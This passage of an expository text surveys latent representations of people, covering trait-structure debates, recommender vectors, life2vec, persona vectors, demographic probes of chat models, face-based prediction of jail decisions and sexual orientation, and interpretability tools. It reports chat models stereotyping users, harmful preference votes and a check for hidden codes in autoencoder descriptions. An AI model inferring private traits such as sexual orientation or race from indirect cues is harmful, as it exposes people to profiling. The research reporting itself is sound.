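| the rater's habits | some people agree with almost any statement |

Only the first two are facts about the rated person that would exist without any ratings. The rater's attitude, often called the halo effect, has turned out to be important. Leising and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 samples in which different traits correlated at 0.16 on average when the same acquaintance rated both, but only at 0.03 to 0.04 when different people rated them. In another study, the general factor in people's self-descriptions grouped flattering words together even when they had opposite meanings, such as "assertive" and "modest".

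Averaging the fictional characters' ratings over 26 volunteers removes most of the effect of one person's likes and dislikes, but not an attitude that all the volunteers share. If everyone detests a villain, his average ratings will be low on many good qualities that the story gives no evidence about. When Geng and colleagues randomly split the volunteers into halves, the two tables of trait relations had a correlation of 0.998. The impressions are therefore extremely reproducible, but Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make them true of the characters.

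### Two readings of the same match

Shweder and D'Andrade would attribute the new results to the meanings of words. Qwen was trained only on text, not on observations of behavior, yet its traits are related to one another much as they are in people's ratings. The embeddings of questionnaire items predict part of the pattern in the answers before any answers exist. If meaning alone can produce the structure, there is less reason to attribute it to personality. Geng and colleagues themselves conclude that the structure is latent in language.

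Their opponents can accept all of these findings. Much of the text that trained Qwen describes what people did, and words such as "friendly" get their meaning from the kinds of behaviour speakers apply them to. Romer and Revelle compare trait ratings to measurements of rectangles. Length and width are different concepts, and a scientist whose measurements reflected the difference would take it as a sign that the instrument worked. By the same reasoning, friendly people are less hostile, and a test that failed to show this would be a bad one. The lexical hypothesis even predicts the match, since it holds that real differences between people have shaped the vocabulary.

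Some positions lie in between. *Personality Reported* argues that meaning and evaluation can make trait scores stable and useful for prediction, even if the scores don't directly measure a person's dispositions. In *Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality*, Saucier describes one approach that defines personality as a set of statements about a person. The structure of those statements would then be part of personality rather than a distortion of it.

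A high correlation between a model and human ratings cannot settle the debate, because it would be expected on either side. Differences between people's answers and the wording of the items are better evidence. Similarity of meaning does not easily explain why insomnia and physical symptoms form a factor, because the items have different meanings. A halo effect does not explain it well either, since a gloomy view of oneself should raise ratings of all the symptoms, not just these. The answers to these items seem to contain information about people that the wording lacks. The case is less clear for agreeableness and extraversion, because they overlap both in people's answers and in the language.

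The dispute affects the emotion vectors less. The human ratings of valence and arousal are judgements about emotion concepts, so vectors that match them reflect what those concepts mean to people. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about which emotions occur together in people. Their main evidence is the vectors' effects inside Claude.

Research on traits still lacks a record of behaviour. Researchers could make one by going through the scripts behind the quiz and counting how often each character lies, helps a stranger, interrupts or keeps a promise. To meet Romer and Revelle's objection, they would have to let an act count in several categories. If Qwen's trait relations resembled the volunteers' ratings far more than these counts, Shweder and D'Andrade's explanation would be much better supported. If they resembled both about equally, the structure in the language would be much more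 likely to reflect how the characters behave.

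## Latent representations of individual people

Directions for warmth or cunning represent traits that many people share to some degree. Some systems instead give each person their own vector. The most familiar are recommender systems, which suggest films or products to customers.

### Vectors for viewers and films

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the method behind most of their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Every film i has a vector q_i and every viewer u a vector p_u, usually with 20 to 100 entries. The predicted rating is

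rating ≈ μ + b_i + b_u + q_i·p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_u is the same measure for the viewer's ratings. The dot product adds the part of the rating that is specific to this combination of viewer and film.

In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe usually gives 0.3 stars less than average. Without the dot product, the predicted rating is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Suppose the vectors are (0.5, 0.8) for *Titanic* and (0.4, −0.5) for Joe. Their dot product is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the prediction drops to 3.7 stars.

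The program learns these vectors by starting with arbitrary values and correcting them after each known rating. If Joe gives *Titanic* 3 stars, 0.7 below the prediction, the program moves his vector slightly in the opposite direction to the film's. With a step size of 0.1, his vector changes by 0.1 × (−0.7) × (0.5, 0.8), or (−0.035, −0.056). The program adjusts the film's vector in the same way. After millions of corrections, viewers with similar tastes have similar vectors, although the program has no information about plots, actors or the viewers themselves.

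Koren and colleagues say that a factor (one entry of these vectors) may measure something obvious, like comedy versus drama, or something less well defined, like quirkiness. They describe other factors as "completely uninterpretable dimensions". The two strongest factors in the Netflix data were easy to interpret. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

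A factor that nobody can interpret may be a mixture of two familiar tastes rather than a new one, because rotating all the film and viewer vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Age and smile were mixed in the same way in the rotated face generator. A viewer's vector may also describe several people, since members of a household can share an account.

### Traits from Facebook Likes

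Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used a similar compression to predict facts about people instead of their next choice. As *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes, they started with a table of which of 55,000 things each user had liked. They used singular value decomposition to reduce each user's row to 100 numbers, then used a regression to predict the user's traits from those numbers.

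Given pairs of people with one from each group, the model correctly identified which was the Democrat and which the Republican in 85% of pairs, which man was homosexual and which heterosexual in 88%, and which person was African American and which white in 95%. This share is called the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing would give 50%. The model predicted people's openness to experience nearly as accurately as their score on a standard personality test predicts their score when they retake it.

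Later results for personality were moderate. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of social media data in which correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The highest accounts for 16% of the variance.

### life2vec

Denmark's national registers record much more of a person's life than a list of Likes does. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) describes life2vec, a transformer trained on these registers. The researchers turned each register entry into a short sentence in an artificial language. A salary payment, for instance, has tokens for job, industry, municipality and income level, while a hospital visit has tokens for diagnosis and type of admission. Each event also carries a date and the person's age. A person's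 life from 2008 to 2015 becomes a long sequence of these sentences.

In the first stage of training, the model fills in hidden tokens and learns a vector of 280 numbers for each of about 2,000 tokens. The 100 income levels started as arbitrary labels, but after training their vectors lay in order from lowest to highest. Birth years were also in order. Diagnoses mostly grouped by their chapter in the official classification of diseases, and some exceptions made medical sense. For example, the code for having a heart implant lay among the codes for heart failure and other heart conditions, although it belongs to a different chapter from heart disease.

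The second stage trains the model to answer a particular question, such as whether someone will die in the next four years, by compressing the whole sequence into one vector. A person therefore has a different life2vec vector for each question. Savcisens and colleagues note that the vectors for predicting a move or a choice of university would be drastically different from those for predicting death.

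Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts a rare event such as death, although the press often quoted life2vec's accuracy of 78%. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 people die within four years. Predicting that everybody survives is 98% accurate but identifies none of the deaths. A model that predicts 40 deaths, 12 of them correctly, is only 96.4% accurate but identifies more than half of the people who die. Savcisens and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predictions and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1. It is zero for the first method and 0.41 for the second. life2vec also scored 0.41 among people aged 35 to 65, after a correction for those whose fate was unknown, and beat the other models by 11%.

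That improvement still leaves individual predictions very uncertain. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox of the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy said she would not quit her job because of such a prediction. Michael Ludkovski, who studies actuarial risk, objected that insurers use risk scores that include uncertainty, rather than predictions of dead or alive. Some deaths also have few advance signs. Among the people life2vec placed in the safest region of its space, the nearest five deaths included two accidents and a heart attack.

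The researchers trained probes for labels such as "manager" and used the resulting directions in the latent space to test what affected the predictions. Moving towards "manager" or "high income" raised the predicted chance of survival, while moving towards "male", "skilled worker" or a psychiatric diagnosis lowered it. These directions show which patterns the model uses, but a promotion wouldn't necessarily lengthen anyone's life, since healthier people may be more likely to become managers.

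life2vec also predicted answers to ten questionnaire items about extraversion, from a panel of 9,794 people. Agreement with the actual answers was above chance for most items but stayed below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one item the model did no better than chance. Work and health records evidently contain some information about how outgoing a person is, but not much.

### Follow-ups in the Netherlands and Germany

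*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of the approach since then, a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One team adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers, with about 4 million people to train on. Their model and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of births a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen. An older method, an ensemble of decision trees, won with 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one.

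Models trained on a survey of about a thousand people reached 0.76. Part of their lead over the register models arose because more people in the survey had children, and the score fell to 0.63 when the proportions were matched. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the best model of each kind on the same people, the register model still had the larger error. A vector built from someone's work, home and family records does not replace asking whether they intend to have a child. The survey included that question, and a model that used only the answer scored 0.64.

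Chance does not explain most of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that a perfect model of the register data could score between 0.88 and 0.96. More data would probably not close the gap, because the register model hardly improved when trained on more than 100,000 people.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a language model trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned it on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. The model correctly predicted both the type of a person's next life event and their age when it happened in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative. When the next event was death, it was right 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3%.

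Liu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model generated life histories that reproduced the gender wage gap and the loss of income that mothers suffer, which they attribute to the sequences of events alone. This is doubtful because the original language model had learned from text in which people discuss both patterns at length, and it might produce them without fine-tuning. life2vec avoids this problem because its tokens had no meaning before training.

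### Learning a person's vector from their writing

Other researchers have used people's own writing, which registers don't contain. In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) tried to derive traits from people's posts instead of questionnaires. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) went further and learned a separate vector for each writer, without using trait labels or a description of the person.

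They start with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model whose weights they never change. Each person i gets a vector z_i of 128 numbers, random at first. A small network called an adapter turns it into 24 vectors that stand in front of the prompt, where they work like an instruction written in numbers instead of words. Training adjusts z_i and the adapter so that the model gives a higher probability to what the person actually wrote. The main loss for a post x after a prompt t is

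−log p(x | t, z_i)

This method learns a vector for each writer from her posts, just as a recommender learns a vector for each viewer from her ratings. Training adjusts the viewer's vector to better predict her next rating and the writer's vector to better predict her next word.

If trained on the loss alone, the adapter could ignore z_i and produce the same helpful prefix for everyone. Cho and Cheong therefore add a penalty unless the loss on a post is at least 0.15 lower with the writer's vector than with another person's. If the loss is 3.00 with the writer's vector and 3.05 with the other person's, the penalty is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A further penalty keeps the vectors short.

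For a new person, a second network estimates the vector from their posts, and 60 more training steps on the same posts refine it. This changes the vector a lot, leaving a cosine similarity of only 0.635 between the refined vector and the first estimate.

Cho and Cheong tested the method on 360 people who had not appeared in training. Using each person's vector, the model answered questions such as what it would do in the first ten minutes of a party where it knew only one person. Separate classifiers, trained on real people's posts, then estimated the person's traits from the answers. The labels came from three sources.

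| Source of the labels | Measure | Right person's vector | Another person's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| types that forum users display beside their names | AUC | 0.782 | 0.468 |
| Big Five questionnaire, essay writers | AUC | 0.588 | 0.513 |
| Big Five test scores, Reddit users | correlation | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The forum types come from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people along four axes, such as introversion versus extraversion and thinking versus feeling. The MBTI has weaker scientific support than the Big Five. If the two groups are equally large and the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.588 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, and an AUC of 0.782 is equivalent to about 0.48. The two questionnaire results are therefore consistent, and the forum result is about three times as strong.

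### Could the posts give the types away?

The forum's members discuss personality types, so they have reason to mention their own. A vector that makes "as an INFP" more probable (INFP is the most common type in the data) lowers the loss on posts that contain the phrase. Cho and Cheong don't describe removing such posts. The classifiers learned from posts on the same forum and could have learned the same vocabulary. The model might then reveal that a person is an INFP by using the words and interests of the forum's INFPs, whether or not it expressed their personality.

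Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the classifiers may respond to topic or vocabulary. They repeated the scoring with two other text encoders, and their method still scored highest. But one of these encoders, MiniLM, mainly captures what a text is about, and it gave an AUC of 0.790, so the check does not rule out topic as the explanation. The questions, however, were about everyday situations and did not prompt the model to mention types, which is some evidence against that explanation. The forum data also covered 8,608 people, several times as many as either of the other sets, which may have helped. Removing every post that names a type and training again would show how much of the result remains. Until someone does this, the questionnaire figures are the safer guide to how much information about personality the vectors contain.

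A smaller experiment suggests that the vectors can work with more than one model. Cho and Cheong kept them fixed and trained a new adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUC for the forum types was 0.592 with the right person's vector and 0.492 with someone else's. For extraversion, however, the AUC was higher with someone else's vector (0.580) than with the right person's (0.529).

### What separates one writer from another

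Linear probes predicted all four MBTI axes from the vectors, with an AUC of 0.741 for thinking versus feeling, 0.687 for extraversion, and about 0.64 to 0.65 for the other two. The four directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105, and Cho and Cheong infer that the vectors store the traits largely independently. The low cosine is weak evidence for this, because random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.07.

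They also correlated the first ten principal components of people's vectors with the four MBTI axes. None of the 40 correlations was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest, between the second component and thinking versus feeling, was 0.393.

A correlation of 0.393 is surprisingly high for a null result. Among 120 people, the number held out from the forum data, it would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 samples and would easily remain significant after the correction. Either the analysis covered only about 60 people or the significance test contains a mistake. The size of the correlation is more informative than its significance. Its square is 0.15, so even the component that matches a trait best shares only 15% of its variance with that trait. The largest differences between writers must mostly reflect something other than these traits.

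Nobody has yet identified what the components represent. The training data combined forum posts, essays and Reddit comments, so a leading component could just separate these kinds of text. Others could reflect favourite topics, age or punctuation. The first three components together account for only 22.6% of the variance, so no small set of differences dominates. One component could represent a psychological tendency that has no name, but the components need the same checks as any other unexplained axis.

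### What chat models infer about their users

A chat model has no stored vector for a new user, but its activations during a conversation can reflect who is writing. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on activations from users' introductions. It also examined stereotyped cues, such as mentions of beer, associated with men, or of going to the mall, associated with adolescents.

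Some probes of this kind are very accurate. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti in which probes for gender, race and socioeconomic status reached an AUC of up to 0.995 from indirect cues. The models in that study refused more than 98% of direct questions about the same attributes.

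A probe's high score may show only that the model and the test writer share a stereotype. Suppose a researcher writes conversations in which every man mentions beer and no woman does. A probe that predicts gender from mentions of beer will be right every time. But if half of real users are men, and 30% of men and 20% of women mention beer, the same probe will be right about 30% of the men and 80% of the women, or 55% of users overall. An accurate model would raise the probability that a user who mentions beer is a man from 50% to only 60%. A model that treats the user as a man is applying a stereotype, even though it starts from the same true correlation.

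In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, to guess each user's attributes from one conversation. The users were real people who had reported their own backgrounds.

| Attribute | Kimi's score | Score for always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
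| age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple rule only for gender and English proficiency. It predicted "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. Probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, generally did better than guessing in some later layers but scored low. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the models do not clearly represent these attributes as directions, at least after a single conversation.

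They then added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the same conversations. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360, while individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's background did. A user who had been discussing a job search got a different salary figure from one who had been discussing travel. Since some groups discuss certain topics more than others, the average advice they receive can differ even if the model doesn't represent the group at all.

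### Replies in Russian to English prompts

During training, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a tool that translates activations into text. In one conversation, the translations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

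The prompt mentioned vodka, a drink stereotypically associated with Russians, but references to Russian appeared in the translations before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, references to the language of the model's reply appeared well before the reply itself, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

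The pattern led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In those examples, the writer of an English prompt really had been a Russian speaker, and slight oddities in the English could help predict the language of the reply. The inference was therefore accurate for the faulty data but wrong for ordinary users. The translations often get details wrong, so the faulty examples are much better evidence than the translations alone.

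Potes Velasco and colleagues looked for a similar inference about Colombians in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a version of the same tool. They wrote 15 short prompts, each in both Spanish and English, for a total of 30. A third of the prompts referred explicitly to Colombia, a third contained one subtle cue, and a third contained no cue. They translated the activations at four points in each prompt into text and counted how often that text mentioned a nationality.

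At the last point, this happened for seven of nine prompts with a subtle cue and two of ten neutral ones (p = 0.023). But the count includes every nationality, and the tool often named Spain, Turkey or Canada. It named Colombia for only one of the nine subtle prompts and none of the ten neutral ones, a difference that chance would produce about half the time. The researchers also made four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The study therefore does not show that the model infers Colombian identity from a subtle cue.

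Qwen's results on neutral prompts suggest a different tendency, to place Spanish speakers in Spain. For a Spanish question about the last metro train at weekends, the translation mentioned Barcelona, and for one about health insurance in a new job, it mentioned starting work in Spain. The tool itself may have supplied these details. If they come from Qwen, they resemble Kimi's excess of young men and native speakers, except that Spain has only about a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers. Spain is therefore a poor guess about who is asking, although much of the Spanish text in the training data may have come from there.

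## Finding human tendencies that nobody had named

Some models predict people's behaviour better than all the variables researchers had thought to measure. Such a model must be using something else, but its accuracy doesn't show what it is. Looking at the model's coordinates rarely helps, because an unlabelled factor, like those in a recommender, may just be a mix of two familiar tastes. People who search a factor for meaning may also find whatever they expected.

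*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) introduces a procedure for turning an unexplained prediction into a hypothesis that people can state and test. The paper applies it to American judges, who decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home.

### How much of the decision is in the photograph

By law, a judge's decision whether to jail a defendant before trial should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, including the charges, previous convictions and booking photographs. Judges had jailed about 23% of the defendants. One model predicted the judge's decision from the written records, and a neural network predicted it from the pixels of the photograph alone.

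In pairs of one jailed and one released defendant, the two models combined assigned the jailed defendant the higher risk 78% of the time. The model using only the photograph did so 62.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the photograph accounts for 12.5 of the 28 percentage points above chance, or 45%. Measured by explained variance, it accounts for 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27%.

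Both figures are shares of what the models can predict, and the models can't predict most of the variation in judges' decisions. The photograph explains only about 3% of the total variance, but the differences between groups are still large. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of jail, based on the photograph, 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

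To check whether the network had only rediscovered known influences, Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and combined these ratings with age, gender and race. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything that viewers can sense but not describe. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. Together, the guesses and the known features explained 22% of the variance in the network's predictions, and gender alone explained most of that. In cases the network had not been trained on, the known features explained 1.6% of the variance in judges' decisions, while the network explained 3.3%.

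The law allows judges to consider risk, and they might be using the face as a sign of it. But this would fully explain their decisions only if the network's predictions were almost twice as strongly related to new arrests as they were among released defendants. Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude only tentatively that the judges are making a mistake.

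### From a space of faces to a word

To find out what the network had learned, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pairs of faces that differed in predicted risk and little else. Real photographs differ in too many ways. If faces had 40 yes-or-no features and only one mattered to judges, two random faces would differ in about 20, and each would look like a possible explanation.

A program could change a photograph's pixels in the direction that raises the predicted risk fastest, but hardly any combinations of pixels are faces, and the result soon stops looking like one. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network on the booking photographs. It consists of a generator, which turns a latent vector z into a picture G(z), and a second network, which tries to tell these pictures from real ones. Training improves each against the other until the generator produces convincing faces.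 If m is the predicted risk of jail, a small step through the latent space is

z′ = z + η ∇m(G(z))

The gradient ∇ lists how much the risk changes with each coordinate of z, and η sets the size of the step. In one example, repeated steps turned a face with a predicted risk of 13% into a similar face with a predicted risk of 41%.

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried the method on age, where they knew the right answer. Participants who saw pairs of faces altered this way picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

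In the study of judges, the researchers again asked other people to name the difference, to avoid reading their own ideas into the faces. Each of 54 paid participants saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk, and was told the answer after each guess. Accuracy started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the person was.

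To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed faces with different risks but equal grooming. They trained a new risk model on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed. Removing a grooming direction, as others had removed the gender direction from word vectors, would have been unreliable because a program could only estimate how well-groomed a generated face was, and its errors would have built up over hundreds of steps. About 22% of the comments on the new model's faces described a wide, round or full face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced.

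### Testing the names

A word that many participants choose may still not describe what the network uses. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore had other people rate the real photographs for each feature on a nine-point scale. The table shows how much of the variance these ratings explain.

| Features | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
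| both | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| both, with all known features and people's guesses | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| all of these and the network's prediction | – | 3.9% |

Although these percentages are small, the quarter of defendants with the least heavy faces went to jail 7 percentage points more often than the quarter with the heaviest. For grooming, the gap was 5.5 points.

The result for heavy faces is more secure than the one for grooming. When the researchers included all the other features, the relation between heavy faces and judges' decisions hardly changed, while the relation for grooming fell by half and was then significant only at the 10% level. Adding grooming to a model that already had everything else raised the explained variance from 2.15% to 2.18%. The grooming result may also be partly an old finding under a new name, because grooming overlaps with features that psychologists had already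 studied. Once the researchers included grooming, attractiveness no longer predicted the network's output, and competence predicted it less strongly.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases until a journal accepted their article. The main results were similar in these cases, so they are unlikely to have come from trying many models on the same data.

People who work in the courts had not fully noticed the two features either. Fifteen employees of a public defender's office and a legal aid society tried to predict the decisions from photographs. When asked what mattered, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. In this smaller set of cases, their predictions and the network's each explained about 1.7% of the variance, and together they explained 3.4%. The two sets of predictions therefore hardly overlapped, so the employees must have noticed something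 in the photographs that the network missed.

This evidence doesn't show that judges react to the features themselves. In a further experiment, participants acted as judges and saw generated faces that the researchers had randomly made more or less groomed, or more or less heavy, regardless of the criminal records shown beside them. Participants were more likely to choose jail for defendants with less groomed or less heavy faces. This makes a causal effect plausible, but the participants were not real judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

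### The part that still has no name

The named features leave 73% of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained. Some of this remainder is real information about judges, because adding the network's prediction to all the named features raised the explained variance in decisions from 2.2% to 3.9%. But this does not show that the remainder consists of undiscovered concepts.

Part of it is error. The network's predictions are often wrong, and a feature that affects only its mistakes has nothing to do with judges.

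Another part probably belongs to features that already have names but that people measured badly. Two people's ratings of the same photograph for grooming had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 10.8 ratings per photograph, and a standard formula gives the reliability of such an average:

10.8 × 0.14 / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) = 0.64

If the raters' errors are independent, a perfect measure of grooming would explain 2.5% / 0.64, or 3.9%, of the variance in the network's predictions. The additional 1.4 points are counted as unexplained, even though they come from grooming, a feature that already has a name.

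Combinations of named features can also end up there. If grooming affected judges' treatment of men but not of women, a regression that gives grooming one fixed weight would miss part of the effect. More flexible formulas for the known features gave similar results, but the researchers could not try every combination.

The procedure also cannot reveal a concept for which people have no words, because participants have to name what they notice, a limit that Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge. Both of their discoveries involve features that ordinary words can describe, but nobody had described the connection between these features and jail. Much of what a latent space can add to psychology may likewise be relations between familiar concepts that nobody had thought to test.

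### A dispute about faces and sexual orientation

A network can predict well even when its makers are wrong about which features it uses. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used more than 35,000 photographs from an American dating site. They turned each face into a vector with a network trained to recognise people, then predicted sexual orientation from the vectors. They tested the model on pairs of one gay and one straight person of the same sex, with one photograph of each. It identified the gay man in 81% of pairs and the lesbian in 71%. People who judged the same kind of photographs were right in 61% and 54%.

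Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the model classified most confidently and concluded that gay men and lesbians tend to have features less typical of their gender. They took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences both the face and sexual orientation.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that grooming, glasses and camera angle could account for the signal. A photograph taken from below, for example, makes the jaw look larger. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits, then used a simple rule to guess which woman in a pair was a lesbian. If only one wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was heterosexual, and otherwise they guessed at random. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions,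 about things like lipstick, hair length and glasses, raised the figure to 70%, close to the network's 71%.

John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) supports only part of this reply. In 20,910 new photographs, the angle of the head did not correlate with sexual orientation. The models' predictions also stayed the same when people changed their makeup, glasses or facial hair. But a model could predict orientation with 63% accuracy for men and 72% for women from photographs so blurred that little more than brightness and colour remained. Bone structure is hard to make out in such images. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the shape of the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

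This study's network and the one in the study on judges both passed tests on new people, but the researchers tested their explanations differently. Ludwig and Mullainathan turned each explanation into a rating, had independent people apply it to real photographs, and checked whether it still predicted the outcome when they included rival explanations, such as signs of poverty, drug use and mental illness. Wang and Kosinski interpreted the average faces themselves and had no measurements of hormones. They used another network to estimate how feminine each face looked, but such a network can respond to makeup and beards as well as to bones, so it could not separate their explanation from its main rival. Only their critics measured eyeshadow and glasses.

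Grooming is a possible answer to the question about judges, because a judge can see that a defendant is scruffy and react to it. When the claim is about anatomy, however, grooming is a rival explanation.

### Hypotheses from text

With text, researchers can get candidate features from a sparse autoencoder instead of generating altered examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues embed each text, such as a news headline, and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They then select the dictionary entries that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks. A language model compares texts that activate an entry with texts that don't, and writes a description, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

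The description is the hypothesis, and researchers test it separately on new texts. A language model marks whether the description applies to each text, and the researchers check whether these marks predict the outcome. The new texts are needed to filter out chance findings. If a dictionary had 1,000 entries and none was related to clicks, about 50 would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance, but only two or three of those would pass again on new texts.

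Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. It produced about twice as many significant hypotheses as competing methods and needed far less computing power. It also recovered more of the correct hypotheses than they did on artificial data with known answers.

Dictionaries differ from one random seed to the next, but this matters less here than when researchers use them to list a network's concepts. Once someone has written the hypothesis in words, anyone can test it without the dictionary, so an unstable entry may still suggest a true statement about headlines. An entry can also predict clicks when its description does not. In that case, the researchers know they have found a pattern that the description fails to capture.

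### What raters reward without saying so

Companies train their chatbots partly on human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one, usually without giving a reason. Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in *What's In My Human Feedback?*

Their method takes the embeddings of the two answers and subtracts one from the other, which removes much of what the answers share, such as the topic. A sparse autoencoder trained on these differences yields entries for contrasts, such as one answer being more informal than the other. The researchers then predict the rater's choice:

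p(choose A) = σ(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

Here σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, z₁ is the value of the first contrast, and β₁ is its weight. If the entry for refusing a request has a weight of −0.8, an answer that refuses but is otherwise equal to its rival wins 31% of the time, because σ(−0.8) is about 0.31.

In seven sets of feedback data, a small number of such features accounted for most of what a model without readable features could predict about the choices. Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, but raters in two other datasets disliked them, so no single dataset here shows that people in general like jokes. On LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

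Because of this last preference, a company that trains on the votes would teach its model to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples and trained a model on the relabeled data, its safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. The experiment shows that the votes affect models, but not why people voted as they did. Some may have liked the toxic answer, while others may have been testing the chatbots or objected to being refused. To distinguish these motives, researchers would have to ask the voters or offer them a third answer that was helpful and harmless.

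### Translating activations into text

All of these methods start from an outcome that someone chose to predict. Natural language autoencoders, the tool that traced the unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, need no such choice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as a round trip from activation to text and back. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer V, turns an activation h into a description. A second copy, the reconstructor R, has to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared error:

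L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This is the loss of an ordinary autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is a paragraph of text.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both copies on summaries of texts that another Claude model had written. The descriptions then explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To check whether the two copies were using a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

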